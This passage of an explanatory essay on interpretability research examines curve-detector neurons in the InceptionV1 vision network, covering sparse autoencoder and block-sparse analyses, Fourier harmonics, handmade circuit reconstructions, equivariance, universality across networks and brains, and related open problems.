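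The new features may not be separate things in the network. An SAE with many features can divide the circle of orientations into finer slices than ten neurons can, even if the network makes no such divisions. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in a language model in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* A manifold here is a curved, low-dimensional shape that a layer's activity traces as some property varies. For curve orientation, it would be a closed loop. An SAE can capture a manifold with a small group of features that work together everywhere on it, or tile it with features that each cover one stretch. In the language model, five kinds of SAE produced a mixture of the two, spreading each manifold over more features than necessary.

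Gorton's curve features, each with its own range of orientations, look like tiles. If they are, they show that activity in 3b distinguishes orientations inside the gaps, but the number of features depends partly on the SAE's size and settings. Bhalla and colleagues also developed a way to regroup tiles based on which features fire together and which exclude each other. Applying it to Gorton's features would show whether the curve features form one group, distinct from lines and boundaries.

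### One feature for every orientation

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, tried to recover the whole loop as a single feature. Cammarata is one of the paper's authors. Their tool, the block-sparse featurizer (BSF), learns small groups of directions called blocks and approximates the activity as

$$\hat{x} = \sum_g z_g D_g$$

where $D_g$ contains the $b$ directions of block $g$ and $z_g$ is a list of $b$ coordinates. In the version they used for curves, the BSF keeps a fixed number of blocks, those with the largest $\lVert z_g \rVert$, and sets the others to zero. An active block can use all its coordinates freely. With two dimensions, for example, a block could represent a curve of strength $s$ and orientation $\theta$ as

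$$z_g = (s\cos\theta,\; s\sin\theta)$$

so that the length of $z_g$ gives the strength and its angle gives the orientation. In an SAE every active direction counts separately towards the sparsity penalty, so it is often cheaper to have one direction for each slice of the circle. Fel and colleagues argue that this is why SAEs break curves up.

They first tested the method on artificial data, in which every example was the sum of four shapes from a set of 128, including lines, circles and spheres. On average, a single block recovered 93% to 97% of a shape's variance, compared with about 53% for an SAE. However, the data had exactly the structure that BSFs assume, so the test shows that BSFs work when that assumption holds, but not whether it holds in InceptionV1.

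In InceptionV1, one 16-dimensional block stayed active for drawn curves at every orientation. To see how it represented orientation, Fel and colleagues split its output into Fourier harmonics. As a curve makes one full turn, the first harmonic goes through one cycle, the second through two and the third through three. These harmonics accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance, respectively.

Any signal, including noise, can be split into harmonics. As a check, described in the paper's appendix, Fel and colleagues kept only the first harmonic of the input, replaced the rest with random noise of equal strength, and passed the result through the same block. The table gives the percentage of variance in each harmonic. Its last column comes from a separate calculation for invented neurons.

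| Harmonic | Network's raw response | Curve block | First harmonic plus noise | Invented bell-shaped neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.6 | 58.9 | 65.6 | 54 |
| 2 | 25.9 | 18.3 | 0.04 | 31 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 12.0 | 0.04 | 12 |
| 4 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 0.04 | 3 |

The block's second and third harmonics are more than 300 times as large as noise would produce, so the check rules out noise. These harmonics also come from the network, whose raw response contains even more of them. But the fourth harmonic is more than half as large as the third, so there is no sharp cut-off after the third.

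But the check doesn't rule out a set of separate neurons. The invented neurons in the last column all have bell-shaped tuning curves with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 25 degrees, and differ only in their preferred orientation. The variance in harmonic $n$ is then proportional to $e^{-n^2\sigma^2}$, with $\sigma$ in radians. These neurons produce substantial second and third harmonics without any shared feature, because their tuning curves are narrow. Their joint activity also traces a closed loop. The Fourier result therefore describes the curve family well but can't show that the loop is more fundamental than the neurons.

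The paper nevertheless concludes that the curve neurons "read from" a single manifold. Its main text and appendix place the curve detectors in the network's early layers but do not name the layer. Comparison with the 2020 neurons and Gorton's features suggests 3b. If the block does come from 3b, its loop consists of the activations of that layer's neurons, including the ten curve detectors. In that case, those neurons help create the loop, and only neurons in later layers could read from it.

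### Echoes and the second harmonic

The second harmonic has the same value for opposite orientations, because

$$\cos\bigl(2(\theta+180^\circ)\bigr) = \cos(2\theta+360^\circ) = \cos(2\theta)$$

A neuron that used only this harmonic would respond equally to curves at $\theta$ and $\theta + 180$ degrees. Fel and colleagues use this to explain why some families of curve neurons repeat after 180 degrees instead of 360, a finding they attribute to the 2020 equivariance article.

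The 2020 article doesn't report that finding. Olah and colleagues wrote that some rotated features, such as straight lines, repeat after 180 degrees because of symmetry. They describe the curve detectors as ten rotated copies, and opposite curves inhibit each other in their circuit, which would make no sense if the two were the same feature. Gorton (2024) later found evidence consistent with this in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, after training a relative of the SAE on 3b's responses to rotated and mirrored versions of each image. The curve features matched themselves only after a full turn, while a line feature also matched itself after half a turn.

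Echoes are the closest thing to a 180-degree repeat in the curve study. Fel and colleagues don't mention them, so any link between echoes and the second harmonic is an inference. It is a reasonable one, but a second harmonic alone isn't enough to produce an echo. Suppose that a neuron's pre-activation is

$$r(\theta) = a_1\cos\theta + a_2\cos 2\theta + a_3\cos 3\theta$$

Before ReLU, the sum of the first three harmonics is $a_1 + a_2 + a_3$ for the preferred curve and $-a_1 + a_2 - a_3$ for the opposite one. With amplitudes of 10, 5 and 3, these sums are 18 and −8, so ReLU removes any response to the opposite curve. With amplitudes of 6, 9 and 1, they are 16 and 2, which gives a weak echo. The first case would explain how 3b can have a strong second harmonic and no echoes.

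Measuring the harmonics of individual neurons in conv2d2, 3a and 3b would test the link. The second harmonic should be large relative to the first and third in neurons with echoes, and its share should fall by 3b. Drawing flatter curves should shrink the odd harmonics and strengthen the echoes, because a straight line looks the same after half a turn.

### Neurons, directions or a manifold

The purity and family claims mean different things depending on the unit chosen. For neurons, the two claims are in tension. The ten curve detectors may each be pure, but they cover some orientations poorly, and the neurons that help fill the gaps respond to two kinds of curve. Still, there is a reason to use neurons as the unit, since ReLU and max pooling act on each one separately. The choice of directions inside a block is arbitrary, because rotating them together leaves the block's output unchanged.

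SAE directions make both claims easier to defend. They cover the gaps, and most of the activity of 3b:359 can be divided between features that each have one meaning. But the family no longer has a definite number of members. Bhalla and colleagues point out that different training runs can divide the same manifold in different and equally valid ways, so the number of curve features depends as much on the SAE as on the network.

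If the manifold is the unit, the family claim means that one feature covers the full circle of orientations. The block's activity at every orientation supports this. Purity then depends on whether anything other than curves activates the block. Its sixteen dimensions leave plenty of room for other content, which drawn curves can't reveal. The obvious check is to repeat Cammarata's blind labelling with photographs sampled across the block's range of activity.

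None of this establishes whether neurons in later layers combine separate curve detectors or read a position on the loop. Olah and colleagues found that curve detectors in 3b feed large circle detectors in 4a, as well as neurons for curves that face away from a centre. The weights from the curve detectors rotate with their orientation. That pattern fits both possibilities equally well, because applying smoothly varying weights to the curve detectors amounts to extracting the loop's lower harmonics.

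Changing the activity directly would be more informative. Bhalla and colleagues gradually moved their language model's activity from a typical "Wednesday" to a typical "Thursday", and the probabilities of related words changed smoothly. Fel and colleagues steered an image generator by moving within its blocks, but did not try this with the curve block. A researcher could show InceptionV1 a 30-degree curve, replace the block's output with its output for a 50-degree curve, and leave everything else unchanged. If neurons in 4a responded as they do to a real 50-degree curve, that would show they use the orientation stored in the block.

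A second edit would test whether later layers use only the manifold or also the curve neurons' activity outside it. The researcher would keep the block's output and remove the part of the neurons' activity that it does not reproduce. If later layers use only the manifold, this should do no more harm than removing an equal amount of random activity. It might do more harm, because the second and third harmonics make up a smaller share of the block's output than of the network's raw response. The block's version of the curve signal is therefore smoother, and later layers may rely on the sharper tuning of individual neurons.

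## How the study shaped the search for circuits

Cammarata and his co-authors began writing one paper on the curve family and later split it into three, as they explain in "Curve Detectors". That article covers how the neurons behave. "Curve Circuits", published in January 2021, covers the weights that produce the behaviour. The third article, which was to compare curve detectors across networks, never appeared in the series.

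The behavioural tests can only reveal responses to images that somebody thought of showing. Examining the weights helps because if a neuron has a second function, its incoming weights should contain some trace of it. The authors therefore promised that the article on weights would add to the evidence for purity.

### Reading the weights and rebuilding them

The curve circuit has about 50,000 parameters over five layers. The first layer contains Gabor filters, which respond to edges at particular angles. The next layers combine these into rough line detectors, then into cleaner line detectors and the early curve detectors of layer 3a. Layer 3b combines both into its curve detectors. At each step, a neuron has positive weights from detectors of simpler shapes that lie along the outline of the shape it detects.

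The last step is the easiest to picture. The connection from one early curve neuron to one later curve neuron is a 5×5 grid of weights, one for each position where the early neuron might fire. Olah and colleagues found that when the two neurons prefer the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid trace out the curve itself, with small negative or zero weights around them. For a curve shaped like a smile, a grid with invented weights might be

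$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&0&0\\ 2&-1&-1&-1&2\\ -1&2&-1&2&-1\\ -1&-1&2&-1&-1\\ 0&0&0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose a smile makes the early neuron fire at 10 in all five positions along the arc. The later neuron then receives 5 × 2 × 10 = 100. A straight line along the fourth row might make the early neuron fire at 4 in all five positions of that row, so the later neuron receives 4 × (2 − 4) = −8. The later neuron can therefore distinguish a long curve from a line, even though each early neuron, which covers a smaller patch, fires for both, though less for the line.

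In the real network, the two ends of the arc are tilted, so early neurons with slightly different orientations match them better. An early neuron turned a little to one side therefore often has larger weights on the side of the arc that it fits.

To test this reading, the team wrote their own curve detector. Olah built the first version and Cammarata expanded it. In this clean-room reimplementation, they set every weight from their understanding of the algorithm instead of copying the trained values. In his 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah described the result as hundreds of neurons over five layers, with weights filled in by a small Python program. Cammarata and colleagues found that the handmade neurons responded to drawn curves in approximately the same way as the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations.

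The handmade network doesn't handle colours and textures as well as the original. InceptionV1 has some of what it lacks in other circuits. Colour-contrast neurons respond to one hue next to its opposite, and Olah and colleagues showed how line detectors use them. A line detector gets positive input when the colours on its two sides differ, whatever the hues, and negative input when the colour changes along its length. A more faithful copy would need these colour circuits and something similar for texture, which would make the program longer and the algorithm harder to summarise.

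The reconstruction is good evidence that the algorithm the team described is enough to detect drawn curves, but weaker evidence that InceptionV1 does nothing else. Olah and colleagues saw no sign in the weights that anything else makes the neurons fire, but they mentioned many smaller weights whose role they didn't understand. A rare second function could depend on those weights, which the handmade network leaves out. Tests on drawn curves wouldn't reveal this difference between the networks, because the algorithm was designed for those images.

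Editing the original network tests an explanation more directly. In an example from Olah's talk, the team removed a later-layer neuron that detects right-facing animal heads with necks, and InceptionV1 then misclassified animals facing right. An equivalent experiment for curves would replace InceptionV1's learned curve neurons with handmade ones and measure how much accuracy remains.

### Ten copies of one circuit

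A circuit of 50,000 parameters is small enough to rebuild by hand mainly because it repeats itself. The mathematical name for the repetition is equivariance. A function $f$ is equivariant if transforming its input has the same effect as transforming its output:

$$f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x)$$

For the curve family, $x$ is an image, $f(x)$ is the list of ten activations at one position, and $g$ is a rotation by 36 degrees, a tenth of a turn. Rotating the image by this angle should move each activation one place along the list, so that each neuron responds as the previous one did to the original image.

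The weights share this symmetry. Connecting ten early curve neurons to ten later ones takes 100 grids of weights. If, apart from rotation, each grid depends only on the angle between the two neurons' orientations, ten grids can describe them all. As in the account of echoes above, each early neuron excites later neurons with matching orientations and inhibits those with opposite ones, whatever its own orientation. Across the whole curve circuit, symmetry reduces what a researcher has to understand by a factor of about 50.

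The curve family satisfies the equation only approximately, because a rotation by 36 degrees can move a curve into one of the gaps between preferred orientations. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that some families have these gaps and that individual members may be wired a little differently. They warned that treating a family as exactly symmetric could leave a researcher with an incomplete understanding. For example, someone who studied 3b:379 carefully and then rotated the explanation ten times would not predict double curve detectors.

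Olah and colleagues also checked whether a network with the symmetry built in would learn the same features. They trained a model loosely based on InceptionV1 in which half the neurons came in 16 rotated copies and the other half had to respond identically to all rotations. They did not tune it and called its accuracy "abysmal". Its version of layer 3b still contained curve detectors, along with detectors for boundaries, fur parting in a particular direction and sharp curves that stick out. They counted this as a successful prediction.

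The prediction is less impressive for the rotations than for the curves, because the design guaranteed that any feature in the first half of the neurons would have 16 copies, but not that one of those features would be a curve. Curves appeared even though the model was such a poor classifier, which suggests that they are easy to learn and don't depend on the details of InceptionV1.

The same model could help with the missing orientations. Its copies are 22.5 degrees apart, so it has no large gaps to fill. If double curve detectors form because of gaps, they should be rare or absent in this model. If they still appear, as a family of 16, they probably have some other use.

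### The comparison that did not appear

Distill's index of the Circuits thread describes "Curve Detectors" as the first of three articles on this family of neurons. None of the nine articles in the index compares curve detectors across networks. That comparison would have tested universality, the claim that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks. It is the boldest of the three claims Olah and colleagues made in *Zoom In*.

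They admitted that their evidence for it was anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network as well as InceptionV1, and had seen a few simple features recur in networks trained on photographs of places. In a later talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah said that curve detectors exist in every vision model the team had looked at. But two neurons can fire on nearly the same photographs and still detect different things, as a detector for fur and one for dogs' bodies might. A proper test would characterise the curve neurons in each network as thoroughly as in InceptionV1, then check whether the same pattern of weights builds them.

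If universality holds in a strong form, researchers could compile what Olah and colleagues called a "periodic table of visual features" and reuse it for each new network. If it mostly fails, they would have to study each network from scratch and concentrate on the few that matter most to society.

Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, distinguishes a modest version of the claim from a bold one. The modest version is that networks with similar designs, training data and tasks tend to learn the same solution. The bold version, which Nanda considers probably false, is that a limited set of important circuits reflects deep principles of how networks learn. The curve evidence supports only the modest version, because Olah and colleagues reported curve detectors only in convolutional networks trained on photographs.

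Evidence from brains tests universality more broadly, since a brain is a very different kind of network. Olah and colleagues thought the strongest support would be a feature that researchers discovered in an artificial network and only later found in an animal. Some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors to them as a candidate. These InceptionV1 neurons respond to fine detail on one side and coarse patterns on the other, which helps locate the edge of an object against a blurred background.

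Researchers have since found similar neurons in mice. Scientific Frontline's *How mice see* (2026) describes visual neurons with two parts that specialise in different spatial frequencies, so that one part responds best to finer patterns than the other. Andreas Tolias of Stanford University explained that an animal needs such signals to separate an object from its background, and Olah and colleagues proposed the same function for the artificial neurons. This resemblance is probably the best evidence so far that artificial and biological vision share a feature beyond simple edges and curves. However, it concerns what the neurons respond to and does not show whether similar connections produce the response.

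Work on the brain area V4 suggests where features might stop being shared. ScienceBlog's *Shrunken AI Models Reveal How the Brain's Visual Neurons Actually Work* reports on compact models, each of which predicts the responses of one V4 neuron. Their early layers were nearly identical and detected edges, curves and colour contrasts. The models diverged abruptly between the third and fourth layers, and each specialised, for example in dots, curves or textures. Curves would then be among the shared early features. But all the models imitate neurons from the same brain area, so some similarity is expected.

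The unpublished comparison would also have helped with the puzzles in InceptionV1. Combing appears in many networks, so its cause is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. Nobody has established that the gaps between orientations are also common across networks. If ten networks had gaps in different places, the gaps would probably be accidents, but gaps at the same orientations would more likely come from the photographs, where gravity and photographers' habits make some orientations more common than others.

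### Months of work on ten neurons

"Curve Detectors" reports that the researchers expected to understand the curve family in a week, but spent months on it and concluded that a complete investigation would fill a book. If every ten neurons took three months, InceptionV1's 10,000 neurons would take one team 250 years.

The researchers didn't think this ruled out reverse-engineering the network, because they had understood the basics of the curve family at first glance. The OpenAI Microscope website shows, within seconds, a neuron's feature visualization and the photographs that excite it most. The team's progress partly supports their view. Olah estimated in 2020 that they understood about 3,000 of the 10,000 neurons quite well, including roughly 80% of those in the early layers.

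A glance at a neuron provides a label, and the curve study contains good reasons to be careful with labels. The tilted-circle neuron 4a:406, for example, could easily pass for a curve detector. Microscope's pictures also show mainly what makes a neuron fire strongly, and most firings of 3b:379 are weak. The months of extra work uncovered the echoes and the fragility, which nobody could have guessed from the label. In his talk, Olah said that no human being understood any non-trivial neural network, and he set the challenge of understanding a single one fully. A catalogue of 10,000 labels would be useful, but it would fall well short of that.

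In the later talk he compared the task to reverse-engineering the Linux kernel, the core of a large operating system, without knowing anything about it. He thought this might be extremely hard but not impossible, and that researchers could start with small parts and work outwards. He stressed the obstacle of superposition. As long as features remain hidden in combinations of neurons, a network could always behave in ways nobody anticipated, however many individual neurons researchers had labelled.

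Some of the labour can be automated. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) took the Distill articles as a "promising template" and extracted circuits by pruning, which removes connections that contribute little. Andrade (2025) applied a similar idea to AlexNet. The algorithm scores each connection by its estimated contribution to the response for one category, removes the lowest-scoring connections until performance reaches a chosen threshold, and then tests the remaining circuit on new images. In related work, *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* reports that the typical category needs only 5% of AlexNet's connections to reach 85% of the unpruned network's score on a test of whether the circuit can replace the original.

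These methods find the connections that matter much faster than a person could. They don't explain what those connections compute, and working that out took most of the effort in *Curve Circuits*. The missing 15% of the score is also a concern for anyone interested in exceptions, because a pruning method that keeps the most important connections could discard the small weights that produce an echo or make a neuron respond to perpendicular lines.

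Another approach is to train networks that are easier to read. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes models in which each neuron connects to only a few neurons in the next layer. For simple algorithmic tasks, the researchers pruned each model to the smallest circuit that could still perform the task. These are language models, and the method can't simplify an existing network such as InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues had made a comparable suggestion for vision, hoping that networks with the right symmetries built in might reduce the complexity of the early layers by another factor of ten.

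### The curve circuit on a list of open problems

In December 2022, Neel Nanda published a list of 200 open problems in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks. Its section on image models draws heavily on the Circuits thread. Nanda wrote that this work had helped convince him that reverse-engineering was possible at all. He also wrote that very few people had followed it up. He still advised most newcomers to work on language models, which he considered more likely to be central to the most powerful AI systems.

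Three of the problems concern the curve circuit directly, and none appears to have a published solution as of December 2026. Problem 7.4 is to find out how well someone can write curve detectors by hand, whether they can include colour, and how much of the original performance they can recover. Nanda writes in a summary of *Curve Circuits* that the handmade neurons mostly recover that performance, but gives no figure. A figure would put a limit on how much of the circuit's useful work the known algorithm leaves out.

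Problem 7.6, which has the hardest rating in the section, proposes causal scrubbing, a method from the nonprofit Redwood Research. The method uses an explanation to predict which changes to a network's activity should not affect its behavior. Suppose the explanation is that 3b:379 uses an early curve neuron only to detect curves of a certain orientation. A tester could then replace the early neuron's activity on a photograph of a clock with its activity on a photograph of a plate that has the same curve in the same place. If the explanation is right, 3b:379 should respond about as before. If its response changes a lot, the early neuron was passing on something else, such as information about the ticks on the clock's rim.

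Nanda expected this to require new ideas, because precisely controlled images are hard to produce. A researcher can swap one name for another in a sentence without changing anything else, but two photographs never differ in only one respect. Drawn curves are easier to control, but they leave out the colours and textures where the known algorithm is weakest. The researcher must also choose what to measure. According to Nanda's glossary, the curve circuit isn't end-to-end, since it finishes at a neuron instead of the network's answer. A change in 3b:379 might affect the final classification a lot or not at all.

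Problem 7.14 is to determine whether curve detectors form suddenly during training. The question was prompted by language models, in which components called induction heads form within a short period. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts that whatever followed it will follow again. Nanda notes that the models' error falls noticeably faster while these heads are forming. To check whether curve detectors form as suddenly in InceptionV1, a researcher would save copies of the network throughout training and show each copy the same drawn curves.

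Other items on the list would extend the missing comparison to newer designs, such as vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Nanda also contributed to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), an agenda for the field drawn up by more than two dozen researchers from companies, nonprofits and universities.

Nanda's list includes neither combing nor the curve neurons' sensitivity to tiny changes. The training experiment could still help explain combing if the researcher also drew curves with small perpendicular lines. If the preference for these lines is a side effect of how the circuit is built, it should appear as soon as the curve detectors do. If the network learns the preference because it helps with wheels or fur, it might appear later, once the deeper layers have begun to recognise those things.
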